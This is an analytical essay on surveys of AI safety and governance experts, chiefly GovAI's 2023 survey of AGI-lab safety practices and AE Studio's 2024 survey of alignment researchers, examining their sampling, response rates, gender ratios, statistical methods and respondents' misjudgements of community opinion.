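Rethink Priorities announced the survey in March 2023 without publishing any results. Readers had to ask for access to an online folder, and Rethink Priorities expected them to follow a policy on sharing its contents. Aird and Räuker posted the forum version under their usernames (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023), and a reader asked why the post didn't include a summary. Another reader answered that the report, which was in the folder, gave the reasons.

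Aird said he had approved every request, usually within a day. By July 2023 he had opened the folder to anyone with the link, though the sharing policy stayed in place. He said this was because he now weighed the risks and benefits differently and because the folder had apparently reached the maximum number of people who could be given individual access.

Although the barrier was low, a sceptic outside the field had to identify themselves to the surveyors before reading the evidence, at least for the first few months. The public announcements give no figure for any question, so someone relying on them can't check whether the experts agreed on anything or compare the respondents' risk estimates with those of the 2020 and 2021 surveys. A third set of estimates might have helped to explain why those two surveys differed so much. The announcements also don't describe the respondents' age, gender,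 country, employer or training.

More than a dozen later forum posts, including reading lists on AI policy and advice to grantmakers, nevertheless link to *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and two training programmes put the report on their reading lists. In April 2023, Muehlhauser's *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* listed policies that he thought would probably reduce the risk, such as licences for developing the most capable models. A footnote referred to the survey for more on intermediate goals, but the post quoted none of its results, so a reader of the post alone could not tell whether the experts had supported or opposed these policies.

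The survey also dated quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just as the fieldwork ended. One of the surveyors later called the timing unfortunate, because ChatGPT and later events had created new policy opportunities, and warned that the report might seem to have odd omissions. The surveyor still thought the report was a good overview for people who already knew the basics, and said that Rethink Priorities might repeat the survey in a year or two. Timing matters more for this survey than for one about long-run risk, because what is worth funding depends on what governments are willing to consider.

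### Tools for alignment researchers

In March 2022 a team from AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in the field, posted *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* as an open link for "established or prospective" alignment researchers. Team member jacquesthibs (2022) posted the findings that December in *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*. Only 22 people answered, and some skipped questions. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports that respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, and complained of having too much to read. Many strongly agreed that an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher, able to comment on drafts, would make them more productive. Some feared that writing assistants would flood the field with half-formed ideas. About half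 published mainly on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, which may reflect where the team found them as much as how the field communicates. The team asked about workplace, experience and type of research, but not about age, gender or country. The team used the language model GPT-3 to summarise the free-text answers and offered the full spreadsheet on request.

### Fifty statements about AGI labs

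*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports GovAI's survey, which ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, when governments were starting to consider rules for the most capable AI systems. The researchers wanted to find out which safety practices already had wide support, so that companies could adopt them and regulators could later write them into law. Jonas Schuett had also co-authored the 2020 survey with two others.

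The team invited 92 experts, and 51 (55%) responded. They defined AGI as AI systems that "reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks". They defined "AGI labs" as organisations trying to build such systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also counted Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. Respondents rated 50 statements, 30 of them compulsory, about what these labs should do. They used a five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or answered "I don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes.

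Support was very high. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed, and the mean rating was 1.39. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. These nine cover the range:

| AGI labs should … | Agree | Disagree | Neither, or don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test their models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 0% | 2% | 51 |
| Commission outside audits before deploying powerful models | 98% | 2% | 0% | 51 |
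| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 4% | 4% | 51 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show that it is safe enough | 84% | 14% | 2% | 51 |
| Notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models | 73% | 10% | 18% | 51 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment | 59% | 15% | 26% | 39 |
| Adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 57% | 6% | 37% | 51 |
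| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 57% | 16% | 27% | 37 |
| Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 42% | 13% | 45% | 38 |

The statement in the last row is the only one without majority support, though supporters still outnumbered opponents by three to one. Nearly half of those who answered took no side. Four of the five statements with the lowest mean ratings were optional, and only 36 to 39 people answered them. Schuett and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about enterprise risk management to their wording. The statement named two frameworks as examples, and they suspect many respondents knew neither.

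### Who answered

GovAI asked two demographic questions. Of the 51 respondents, 32 (63%) were men, 14 (27%) were women and five (10%) preferred not to say. For sector, respondents could tick more than one box:

| Sector | Respondents |
|---|---|
| AGI lab | 25 |
| Academia | 13 |
| Nonprofit organisation | 7 |
| Think tank | 6 |
| Other tech company | 1 |
| Consulting firm | 1 |
| Government | 0 |
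| Other | 1 |
| Preferred not to say | 3 |

Of the 51 people who judged what AGI labs should do, 25 (49%) worked at one. The paper gives this share as 43.9% because it divides 25 by the 57 boxes ticked instead of by the number of people.

The survey did not ask about age, country, training, seniority or politics, but 33 respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as their employer. The named respondents also included Muehlhauser and one researcher from GovAI itself. The other 18 respondents stayed anonymous, so the balance between companies in the full sample could be different.

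### Did lab employees agree most?

Schuett and colleagues report that respondents from AGI labs supported the practices more strongly than other respondents. The mean rating was 1.54 for labs, 1.36 for civil society (think tanks and nonprofits) and 1.16 for academia, and they found the labs' lead over each of the other groups statistically significant. They suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more, but the finding is weaker than it looks.

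The researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first is higher. This count, U, can't exceed the number of pairs. The 25 people from labs and 13 academics form only 325 pairs, but the reported U is 325,295. The test must therefore have compared individual ratings, treating up to 50 answers from one person as if they came from 50 people. Someone who readily ticks "strongly agree" will do it many times, so the test makes the evidence for a difference look much stronger than it is.

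The means are also hard to reconcile with the paper's results for each statement. Averaged over all 50 statements, the mean ratings are about 1.45 for academics, 1.42 for lab respondents and 1.34 for civil society. These results cover only 11 of the 13 academics, but the other two would have had to disagree with the statements on average to bring the academic mean down to 1.16. GovAI published its other data but withheld each respondent's sector to protect their anonymity, so outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy.

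The following gaps on individual statements are larger, but none was statistically significant. Lab respondents rated notifying state actors 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 among academics and 1.0 in civil society. They were also less keen on pausing when they find dangerous capabilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else), and keener on letting other labs scrutinise their models (1.2, against 0.3 and 0.2 in the other two groups). This could mean that lab employees prefer oversight by their peers to oversight by governments, but with 50 statements and so few people in each group, chance alone would produce some large gaps. Men and women did not differ significantly on any statement.

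### How broad is the "broad consensus"?

The paper and its June 2023 summary, *New Survey*, report a "broad consensus" among leading experts. Nonresponse does little to undermine this finding. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment. If all 41 people who didn't answer had disagreed, 50 of the 92 invited, or 54%, would still have agreed. The same calculation gives a majority for 16 of the 50 statements, and few surveys of the field have findings that would hold if every nonrespondent had disagreed.

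The worst case covers only the 92 people on the list, though, which GovAI compiled. The team first picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and roles, and also considered each person's availability and willingness to take part. They were looking for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. A researcher who thinks AGI is a distraction from the harms of existing AI is unlikely to have built such a record, so would probably not have been invited.

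Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some leading experts, that their list was likely biased towards people they knew, and that respondents may differ from non-respondents. They recommend that future surveys include junior researchers and people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. They also argue that the field is small and that their 92 invitees include a large share of its leading experts. This is plausible if the field consists of people who work on AGI safety, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether AI experts in general would support the same rules.

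The statements were also easy to agree with. One was that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", which few people would be likely to oppose. None required respondents to choose between practices or accept a stated drawback. In all 50, agreeing meant supporting more caution or openness by the labs, so a general tendency to agree with survey statements would have pushed every result in the same direction. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of practices that had broad support. Such agreement is a reasonable basis for choosing what to work on next, but weak evidence that the same people would support a specific law.

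Comparisons between statements are more reliable. For example, respondents clearly preferred outside audits to notifying rival labs. The survey did not ask why. Some may have opposed notifying rivals, while others may have thought it unrealistic. A survey with more than one round could help distinguish these views. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used one such method, a two-round Policy Delphi, to look for disagreement as well as consensus on AI governance among European policymakers, researchers and NGOs. A 2025 survey of technical experts borrowed GovAI's approach.

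### Why about half the people on these lists answered

Response rates for the 2020 survey, the Rethink Priorities survey and the GovAI survey were between 47% and 56%, more than three times the rate for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Most people invited to the AI Impacts survey had no connection with the surveyors.

None of the surveyors tested what caused the difference, but several explanations are likely. The people on the lists worked on the subject and often knew the surveyors or their organisations. Those who answered Rethink Priorities could expect a large funder of their field to read the results. GovAI's form was short. Its team also sent a reminder, asked again for responses at a workshop it held for the people on the list, and followed up by email in the last three days.

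Considering experts' willingness to respond when choosing whom to invite, as GovAI did, also directly raises the response rate. If a surveyor lists 112 experts, drops 20 who seem unlikely to reply, and receives 51 answers from the remaining 92, the response rate is 55%. If the surveyor had invited all 112 and the 20 had not replied, the rate would have been 46% with the same answers. The higher rate is therefore not better evidence, and readers can no longer count the 20 experts as nonrespondents.

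Surveys are particularly likely to miss doubters in this way. Astral Codex Ten noted that in surveys of AI experts in general, the least speculative-minded might find the whole topic stupid and not respond. Their missing responses at least lower the response rate. A survey sent only to people known for their work on AI risk leaves doubters out entirely, along with newcomers who have not yet published and researchers the surveyors have never met.

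The lists also overlap. Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk are both on the 2020 survey's list and among the affiliations of GovAI's named respondents. Some people have probably answered two or three of these surveys, so similar results across the surveys are not fully independent evidence.

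## How AE Studio recruited alignment researchers in 2024, and who answered

In February 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company then new to alignment research, posted an open link to a survey, which could reach alignment researchers missing from earlier surveyors' hand-picked lists. About 125 people answered, more than in any earlier survey of the field. AE Studio also asked them far more about themselves than earlier surveyors had, and its results are the source of the figure that alignment research has nearly nine men for every woman.

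### A form and a $40 donation

On 3 February 2024, Cameron Berg of AE Studio posted *Survey for alignment researchers* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public discussion of alignment. The post linked to a Google Form with an estimated completion time of 5–10 minutes. For every alignment researcher who completed it, AE Studio would give $40 to an AI safety organisation that the respondent picked from a list. Respondents could also ask for a personal report comparing their answers with everyone else's.

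The form began with background questions, followed by standard psychological scales covering personality and moral values, and then a series of statements about the field. Respondents rated each statement twice, first giving their own view and later predicting what the alignment community as a whole would say. The form took longer than Berg had promised. AE Studio's updated announcement, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, raised the estimate to 10–15 minutes. One respondent took 30 minutes, about half of it on optional written answers, and another took 20.

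On 22 February the company began a parallel survey on the EA Forum. In *Survey for EAs* (2024), Cameron B, Judd R and Hodgeson offered effective altruists the same $40 donation, and about 250 people responded. On 9 March, when the total had reached about $10,000, AE Studio stopped donating for new responses to either survey but kept accepting them.

### Who counted as an alignment researcher?

The announcement did not define "alignment researcher". One reader asked whether the term covered people who had taken an introductory course, were in a training programme, or had never posted on LessWrong. AE Studio replied that respondents could give such details on the form, and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part.

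The rule for donations was stricter. Only alignment researchers with current grant funding were eligible, according to a footnote in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The write-up still calls all of the roughly 125 respondents alignment researchers.

The donation records indicate roughly how many respondents met the stricter rule. AI Safety Camp received 37 donations, the training programme MATS 26, the research organisation FAR AI 11, the Center for AI Safety eight, the Future of Humanity Institute six, and Catalyze Impact, which supports new safety organisations, five. These 93 donations of $40 each add up to $3,720, matching the total in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). About 32 respondents, a quarter of the sample, therefore earned no donation.

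Some of those 32 may have been eligible but answered after 9 March. AE Studio reported that about 80% of respondents, or roughly 100 people, had some form of funding for their work, so about a fifth of the "alignment researchers" in the results had no funding for alignment research. If everyone with funding was eligible, about seven of the 32 answered too late and 25 did not qualify. This split is uncertain because of the rule's wording. A salaried researcher at Anthropic, for example, has funding but not a grant, and AE Studio did not explain how it treated such people.

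AE Studio kept these people in its analysis. It reported that stricter criteria made no statistical difference to the key results, and pointed out that anyone could filter the data differently. One reader did so and found that about 55% of respondents with a published paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those without one. The reader asked which group the analysis should rely on. AE Studio answered that both figures were interesting, which does not settle what "alignment researchers" think.

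### The sample's makeup

AE Studio released the anonymised answers to both surveys along with the code for a tool that analyses them, and both are still online.

The alignment sample contained 124 people. AE Studio's write-up mostly gives rounded percentages, so the numbers of people below are approximate, except for the four conservatives:

| Characteristic | Share of sample | People |
|---|---|---|
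| Men | 84% | 104 |
| Women | about 10% | 12 |
| Under 30 | more than half | 63 or more |
| More than one year in alignment | about 75% | 93 |
| Two or more years in alignment | about 40% | 50 |
| Leading, or helping to lead, an alignment organisation | 18% | 22 |
| Receiving some funding for their work | about 80% | 99 |
| Politically progressive to some extent | about 55% | 68 |
| Conservative | 3% | 4 |

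AE Studio's figures put men at 84% of the 124 respondents and the ratio of men to women at almost nine to one. This implies about 104 men and 12 women, with around eight people who gave another answer or none. Reading the ratio as "90% men" therefore overstates the share of men by about six points.

The respondents who were neither progressive nor conservative varied in their politics, and many wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio combined under "Other". The write-up gives no figures for country or academic training. When a reader asked about geographic diversity, AE Studio said the survey had touched on geography and offered a comparison between people living in or near cities and everyone else.

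Respondents could name their employer if they wished. AE Studio's list of the organisations they named has 25 entries, but AI Safety Camp appears twice, under its name and its initials, so there are 24 organisations. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, the Future of Humanity Institute, two universities (Carnegie Mellon and Dalhousie), and several training programmes. It does not include MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, or Google DeepMind, where a third of GovAI's named respondents worked. An entry shows only that at least one person from that organisation responded and chose to name it, so the list could account for as few as 24 of the 124 respondents.

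### How precise is nine to one?

Even if the respondents were a random sample of alignment researchers, a sample this small would give only a rough estimate of the field's gender ratio. If 10% of 125 people are women, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 6% to 16.5%, which is a range from about 16 men for every woman to about five.

The sample was not random, though. If women answered AE Studio's form at 66% of the overall rate, as they did AI Impacts' 2023 survey, they would make up about 15% of the people it reached (their 10% share of respondents divided by 0.66). If LessWrong's readership is more male than the field, a form posted there will also draw too few women, even if they respond as readily as men.

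AE Studio's survey of effective altruists used much the same questions and offered the same $40, yet it drew only about two men for every woman. This suggests that something other than the sponsor, format or incentive accounts for most of the difference in gender ratio between the two surveys. It could be the makeup of the field or of the forum, but the surveys cannot separate these because AE Studio changed both at once.

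A reader also asked what share of all alignment researchers the survey had reached. Around the same time, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues estimated in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers. On that estimate, AE Studio heard from about a quarter of the field if every respondent belonged to it, and from 19% if only the 93 who earned a donation did. In the first case, women could make up anywhere from 2% to 77% of the field, depending on how many of the researchers who didn't respond were women. Narrowing that range requires figures from other sources, and the best available come from MATS.

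### Mentors, scholars and applicants at MATS

MATS pairs people who are entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. A commenter writing on its behalf under AE Studio's results gave the ratios for its recent programmes, and MATS has since published counts of its applicants in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, part of an analysis that MATS (2026) produced in May of that year. Taken together, they give this picture:

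| Group at MATS | Men per woman | Women's share of men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 8% |
| Scholars, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20% |
| Applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
| Applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| Applicants, cohort 7 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Applicants, cohort 8 | 2.6 | 28% |
| Applicants, cohort 9 | 2.4 | 30% |
| Applicants, cohort 10 (summer 2026) | 2.1 | 32% |

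The winter programme had 63 scholars, about 13 of them women at a ratio of four to one. AE Studio's sample was twice as large but had only about 12 women. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since 20% lies outside the 6% to 16.5% interval. The scholars were newcomers, who may differ from the rest of the field, but 60% of AE Studio's respondents had also spent less than two years in alignment.

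The mentors' ratio of 12 to 1 is closer to AE Studio's, but Rocket and colleagues name only 23 mentors, so that ratio corresponds to about two women. If one more mentor had been a woman instead of a man, the ratio would have been about 7 to 1.

The MATS commenter thought the figures pointed to a large recent change in who was entering the field, and asked whether AE Studio's more experienced respondents were more likely to be men. AE Studio saw no major differences. Its reply is loosely worded, but it seems to put the ratio of men to women at about 5 to 1 among people with less than six months' experience, 8 to 1 among those with less than a year, and 9 to 1 at the other cut-offs. The commenter expected this pattern, but one or two people could have produced it. Only about 31 respondents had a year's experience or less, which at 8 to 1 means three or four women, and the group with less than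 six months' experience is smaller still. AE Studio suggested that the change at MATS might be too recent to show up fully in its data.

The later counts support the commenter. Among applicants who gave their gender, women's share rose in each cohort from the seventh to the tenth, which had 430 women and 918 men. The commenter's summer 2024 figure of 2.6 to 1 is harder to check. The winter 2023–24 programme was the fifth, which would make summer 2024 the sixth, and MATS leaves the sixth cohort out of its analysis, saying it did not collect demographic data. The figure must have come from some other record.

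MATS does not seem to turn women away more often than men. Across the four cohorts, about 8% of both male and female applicants met the standard that mentors set (194 of 2,376 men and 77 of 989 women). This matters because applicants are not yet researchers, and a programme that accepted few women would not change the field's gender balance.

MATS had also added tracks in policy and governance by 2026, which weakens the comparison with AE Studio's survey of technical researchers. In an earlier breakdown of 719 applicants' interests, AI governance leaned most towards women, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, leaned most towards men. Some of the rise in women's share may therefore have come from people who do not plan to do technical work. MATS says it cannot tell whether the programme or the pool of potential applicants caused the change.

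Men most likely outnumbered women by a wide margin among established researchers in 2024, and by a much smaller margin among people trying to enter the field. If so, the field's gender ratio depends on how much experience someone needs to count as a member.

### Did the form put senior researchers off?

One commenter on the results had given up partway through the survey because it was longer than the announcement had suggested and had compulsory questions they didn't want to answer. They doubted that a little-known for-profit company that was new to the field would attract a useful set of respondents. They guessed that those who finished were mostly junior people who valued their time less and often didn't work in alignment full-time, and that many of the "leaders" ran small, informal organisations. The commenter called this speculation from a hazy memory.

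AE Studio replied that a person's expectations while filling in a survey are weak evidence of who else fills it in. It pointed to the list of organisations, the 80% of respondents with funding, and the 75% with more than a year's experience. It also argued that the survey had been worth people's time, since a $40 donation for about 15 minutes comes to $160 an hour, roughly the hourly pay of someone earning $330,000 a year.

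These figures rule out the harshest version of the objection, that the respondents were mostly hobbyists. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the sample was junior. Of the 75% with more than a year in the field, nearly half had less than two years, and most respondents were under 30. The sample may have been unusually young, or it may have accurately reflected a young field.

The figure for leaders somewhat supports the commenter's suspicion. If 18% of the people in a field lead or help to lead an organisation, there are only four or five other people for each leader. The field may consist of very small groups, or people who helped to run a reading group or a three-person project may have ticked the box. The published list includes both Anthropic and projects with a handful of members, which fits either explanation.

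The rate of $160 an hour drops to $80 for the respondent who took half an hour. The money also went to charity, so it would have appealed most to people who cared about the charities on the list and had little to give themselves, which describes a student better than a well-paid researcher at an AI company. Some people left the survey partway through, as the commenter did, but AE Studio did not report how many.

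Another respondent described how the donations could affect who took the survey. Someone had promoted it in AI Safety Camp's Slack workspace while the camp's future funding was in doubt. The respondent filled in the form largely to earn the camp $40, and was unsure whether they had done enough alignment work to count as a researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other organisation.

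AE Studio answered that the camp had publicly appealed for money, which could have made it popular with people who had no connection to it. Only seven of the 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, but that number is probably too low, because naming an organisation was optional and former participants might not have described themselves as involved. Both explanations may be partly right, and both involve the donation offer. An appeal for funds gives an organisation's supporters a reason to complete a form that pays it $40, a reason that researchers with no favourite charity don't have.

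### What happened with the effective altruists

AE Studio's parallel survey of effective altruists gives a rough test of the recruitment method, because its results can be compared with those of a larger survey of effective altruists run by Rethink Priorities. There was no larger survey of alignment researchers to use for the same comparison.

AE Studio's respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. A member of the team behind the larger survey objected that its data showed the opposite. In that survey, the more involved people were in effective altruism, the more they favoured work on AI risk. The more than 500 respondents who worked at effective altruist organisations rated AI risk and biosecurity highest, as did the more than 800 who did direct work on a cause.

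AE Studio at first attributed the difference to involvement. It said it had looked for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, while the larger survey included anyone with an interest. The objector replied that this could not be the reason, because the most involved people in the larger survey differed most from AE Studio's sample.

The donation records also cast doubt on AE Studio's description of its sample as almost entirely highly engaged. AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each respondent who met the five-hour rule, and it made 164 donations for about 250 responses. Some of the other 86 or so responses must have come in after 9 March, only 16 days after the survey opened. But AE Studio had also welcomed people who fell short of the rule. Under the announcement by Cameron B and colleagues, a man who gave away all his income above a cap and volunteered a few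 hours a month asked whether the survey was for him. Berg told him that his answers would count but would not earn a donation, and the man said he would fill it in.

The kind of people who responded may matter more than how involved they were. Of the 164 donations, 81 (49%) went to animal charities, including 31 to Wild Animal Initiative alone. Rethink Priorities' respondents, asked to divide resources between causes, gave animals about 24% on average. The gap is large, although choosing one charity isn't strictly comparable to dividing a budget. The objector also noticed that nearly twice as many of AE Studio's respondents gave animal welfare the top rating as the second-highest, whereas ratings in the larger survey were spread fairly evenly around the middle. A cluster of committed animal advocates would produce this pattern. Perhaps someone shared the link inside an animal charity, as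 someone did at AI Safety Camp, though nobody reported this.

AE Studio's survey design had the same effect. Its survey of effective altruists was intended for those not involved in technical alignment, which removed many of the people most likely to rate AI risk highly. A LessWrong commenter raised this problem, noting that many people belonged to both communities and few would fill in two forms. AE Studio replied that it had been cautious about excluding anyone, and that its main results held when it filtered the samples in different ways.

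The questions were also worded differently. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could call all of them very promising. Rethink Priorities asked about priorities and resources, where more for one cause tends to mean less for another. The objector added that "promising" might suggest something new and undeveloped. Because the surveys differed in wording, eligibility rules and recruitment, comparing them can't show how much of the disagreement came from recruitment alone.

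AE Studio defended its findings but made some concessions. It changed a heading that had called effective altruists "lukewarm" about longtermism to say they were "not collectively aligned" about it. It also said that, when deciding what to do, it would trust the larger survey's results on priorities more than its own ratings of how promising each cause was.

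## What alignment researchers told AE Studio about their views and personalities

In results from early 2024, AE Studio found that respondents often predicted the alignment community's opinions wrongly. For instance, most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. The company also scored respondents on personality and moral values, and compared them with the general population and with the effective altruists in its parallel survey.

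### Two answers to every statement

Respondents first rated each statement in the form "I think X" on a five-point Likert scale, and later saw it again as "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X". AE Studio then compared the spread of respondents' own opinions with the spread of their predictions about the community.

Respondents could choose only one answer to describe the whole community, so the distribution of predictions could differ from the distribution of actual views even if nobody was mistaken. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers somewhat agree with a statement, the other 40 strongly disagree, and all 100 know this. If each of them predicts the majority view, predicted support is 100%, while actual support is 60%. A result in which most people hold one view and most predict the opposite is much harder to explain this way.

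AE Studio suggested that a future survey could let people predict the full distribution of answers. Researchers on climate opinion do something similar when they measure the gap between estimated and actual opinion in percentage points. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a study of eleven countries, found that Brazilians underestimated the share of people who think climate change is mainly human-caused by about 12 points, and people in China overestimated it by about 17.

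The one-tick problem matters most for a finding about intelligence. One item was about the single quality that makes a person most effective. AE Studio reports that both samples overestimated how much their community values high intelligence, and underestimated how much it values a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. Among effective altruists, the overestimate was about 2.5-fold. But if 40% of a group choose intelligence, and it is the most common choice, members who know the group's views perfectly could all predict "intelligence", which alone would produce a 2.5-fold overestimate.

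The version of the results that Berg and colleagues published on the company's website leaves out the effective altruists and gives the factor of 2.5 for alignment researchers. The figure for alignment researchers is probably an editing mistake, because the original write-up gives 2.5 for effective altruists and says the effect was strongest among them.

### Opinions in early 2024

Respondents generally did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. They also doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio later wrote in an open letter that fewer than one in ten thought current methods would succeed in time (at most 12 of the 124 respondents). In the letter, it called them "top alignment researchers", although the survey was open to anyone associated with alignment and about a fifth of respondents had no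 funding for their work.

Despite this pessimism, respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. The two answers are compatible, since a researcher can expect significant progress without expecting a full solution in time.

To find out which research looked most promising, AE Studio used the categories of an online overview called *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. The results came out in this order:

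1. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and interpretability.
2. Work on controlling existing kinds of AI, for example by removing deception or editing models.
3. Getting AI systems to solve alignment themselves, as OpenAI's "superalignment" programme planned to do.
4. Theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility, which means building AI that accepts correction.

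The ranking comes from adding up points, from −2 for "very unpromising" to +2 for "very promising". These totals don't show how much respondents disagreed. If half gave an approach +2 and half gave it −2, it would score zero, the same as an approach that left everyone indifferent. A group of respondents could therefore be enthusiastic about theory despite its low score.

A MATS representative commented under AE Studio's results that the program's summer 2024 applicants and interested mentors had similar priorities, with understanding existing models first and theory last. This supports AE Studio's ranking, but the two groups probably overlap, since 26 of AE Studio's respondents directed their donation to MATS.

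More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A commenter objected that this was two questions in one, because a person might want a slowdown but oppose a pause. AE Studio replied that it wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace of progress acceptable, and that the "or" did not matter for that purpose. That is reasonable, but the figure does not show how many researchers support a pause.

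The result also depends on who responded. If 65% of respondents truly supported a slowdown, but supporters were twice as likely as other researchers to respond, support in the field would be about 48%. Respondents with published papers were less supportive than the rest, though most still agreed.

The write-up's headline is that alignment researchers think AGI is more than five years away, which is a stronger claim than their answers support. AE Studio asked whether they agreed that AGI would arrive within five years, and someone who gave it a 40% chance or had no opinion might not have agreed. In the body, AE Studio writes more carefully that most researchers "do not actively expect" AGI in that period. The write-up doesn't define AGI. Answers about superintelligent AI within five years followed a similar pattern. The five years run to early 2029, and surveys from 2026 give more recent forecasts.

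Two more items concerned capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Respondents tended to disagree that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. They also tended to disagree that pursuing one of the two goals rules out the other, but they predicted that the community would see the two kinds of work as incompatible. AE Studio suggested that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work could speed them up only a little. Respondents may instead have thought that some alignment research is worth the risk, or that studying safety requires capable models. Two of them told the company that the wording was unclear.

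### False consensus or pluralistic ignorance?

AE Studio describes these wrong predictions as results of the "false consensus effect" type. Psychologists use that term for something else.

The term comes from *The “False Consensus Effect”*, a 1977 paper by Ross, Greene and House. They gave 320 Stanford undergraduates short stories that ended in a choice, and asked what share of their peers would choose each option. In one story, a supermarket asks to use a customer's filmed remarks in an advertisement. Students who would agree estimated that 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse estimated that 57% would agree. False consensus means that each side thinks its own choice is more common than the other side thinks it is, which can happen even if the average estimate is correct.

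In *pluralistic ignorance*, people privately hold one view while thinking that most others hold another. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, defines it as a gap between a group's actual average view and the average its members perceive. In an early survey of American students, most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. But they believed they were outnumbered, and consistently voted to keep minorities out.

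A group can show both effects at once. Suppose three of ten researchers expect AGI within five years, and all ten guess what share of the group expects it:

| | Average guess of the 3 who expect AGI | Average guess of the 7 who don't | Average guess of all 10 | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only false consensus | 44% | 24% | 30% | 30% |
| Only pluralistic ignorance | 66% | 66% | 66% | 30% |
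| Both | 80% | 60% | 66% | 30% |

To detect false consensus, an analyst has to match each person's prediction with that person's own view. The write-up instead compares the whole group's opinions with the whole group's predictions, which can reveal only pluralistic ignorance. That is also the better description of most of the results:

| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they predicted | Effect |
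|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community expects it | Pluralistic ignorance |
| Safety and capabilities work | Compatible | The community thinks them incompatible | Pluralistic ignorance |
| Significant progress before AGI | Fairly hopeful | The community is not very hopeful | Pluralistic ignorance |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | The community is lukewarm | A milder form of pluralistic ignorance |
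| Value of high intelligence | Lower than predicted | Higher than the actual value | Pluralistic ignorance, unless the one-tick format caused it |
| Ranking of research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first | The same ranking | No pluralistic ignorance |

The multidisciplinary result is a milder case of pluralistic ignorance because respondents underestimated support without clearly predicting that a majority would be opposed. Some researchers would not count it as pluralistic ignorance at all. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes the phenomenon as typically a majority wrongly believing itself to be a minority.

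One common cause is that a group's most visible members are not typical of it. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* cites a 1972 study at Vassar College, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal students and staff were the most vocal. Something similar could happen in alignment if people who expect AGI soon write about it more than people who don't. Some respondents complained in their written answers that a few thought leaders had too much influence. Nobody has tested whether this explains the predictions.

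Another possibility is that the predictions were right and the sample was unusual. Respondents predicted the views of "the community as a whole", but AE Studio could only check their predictions against the people who filled in its form. In its survey of effective altruists, for example, respondents predicted that effective altruists would favour AI risk. Their own ratings did not favour it, although those of the most involved people in Rethink Priorities' larger survey did. AE Studio noted that the predictions were closer to the larger survey's earlier results than its respondents' own ratings were. It concluded that effective altruists had misjudged their community, but the respondents may have judged it correctly and been untypical of it themselves.

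The same could be true of the alignment sample. If researchers at AI companies expected AGI sooner than others did and were less likely to take the survey, respondents could have been right about their colleagues.

### Personality and moral values

The form included a questionnaire on the *Big Five*, the most widely used scientific model of personality. Psychologists derived the model by finding which self-descriptions tend to go together. It scores people on five traits:

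- Openness is interest in new ideas and experiences.
- Conscientiousness is being organised, thorough and responsible.
- Extraversion is sociability, energy and assertiveness.
- Agreeableness is a tendency to cooperate and sympathise with others.
- Neuroticism is sensitivity to negative emotions such as anxiety.

Alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. They scored slightly lower on agreeableness, but not significantly. The extraversion result surprised one commenter, who thought it might reflect selection. The commenter, who described themselves as strongly introverted, doubted they could have entered AI safety without constantly approaching people.

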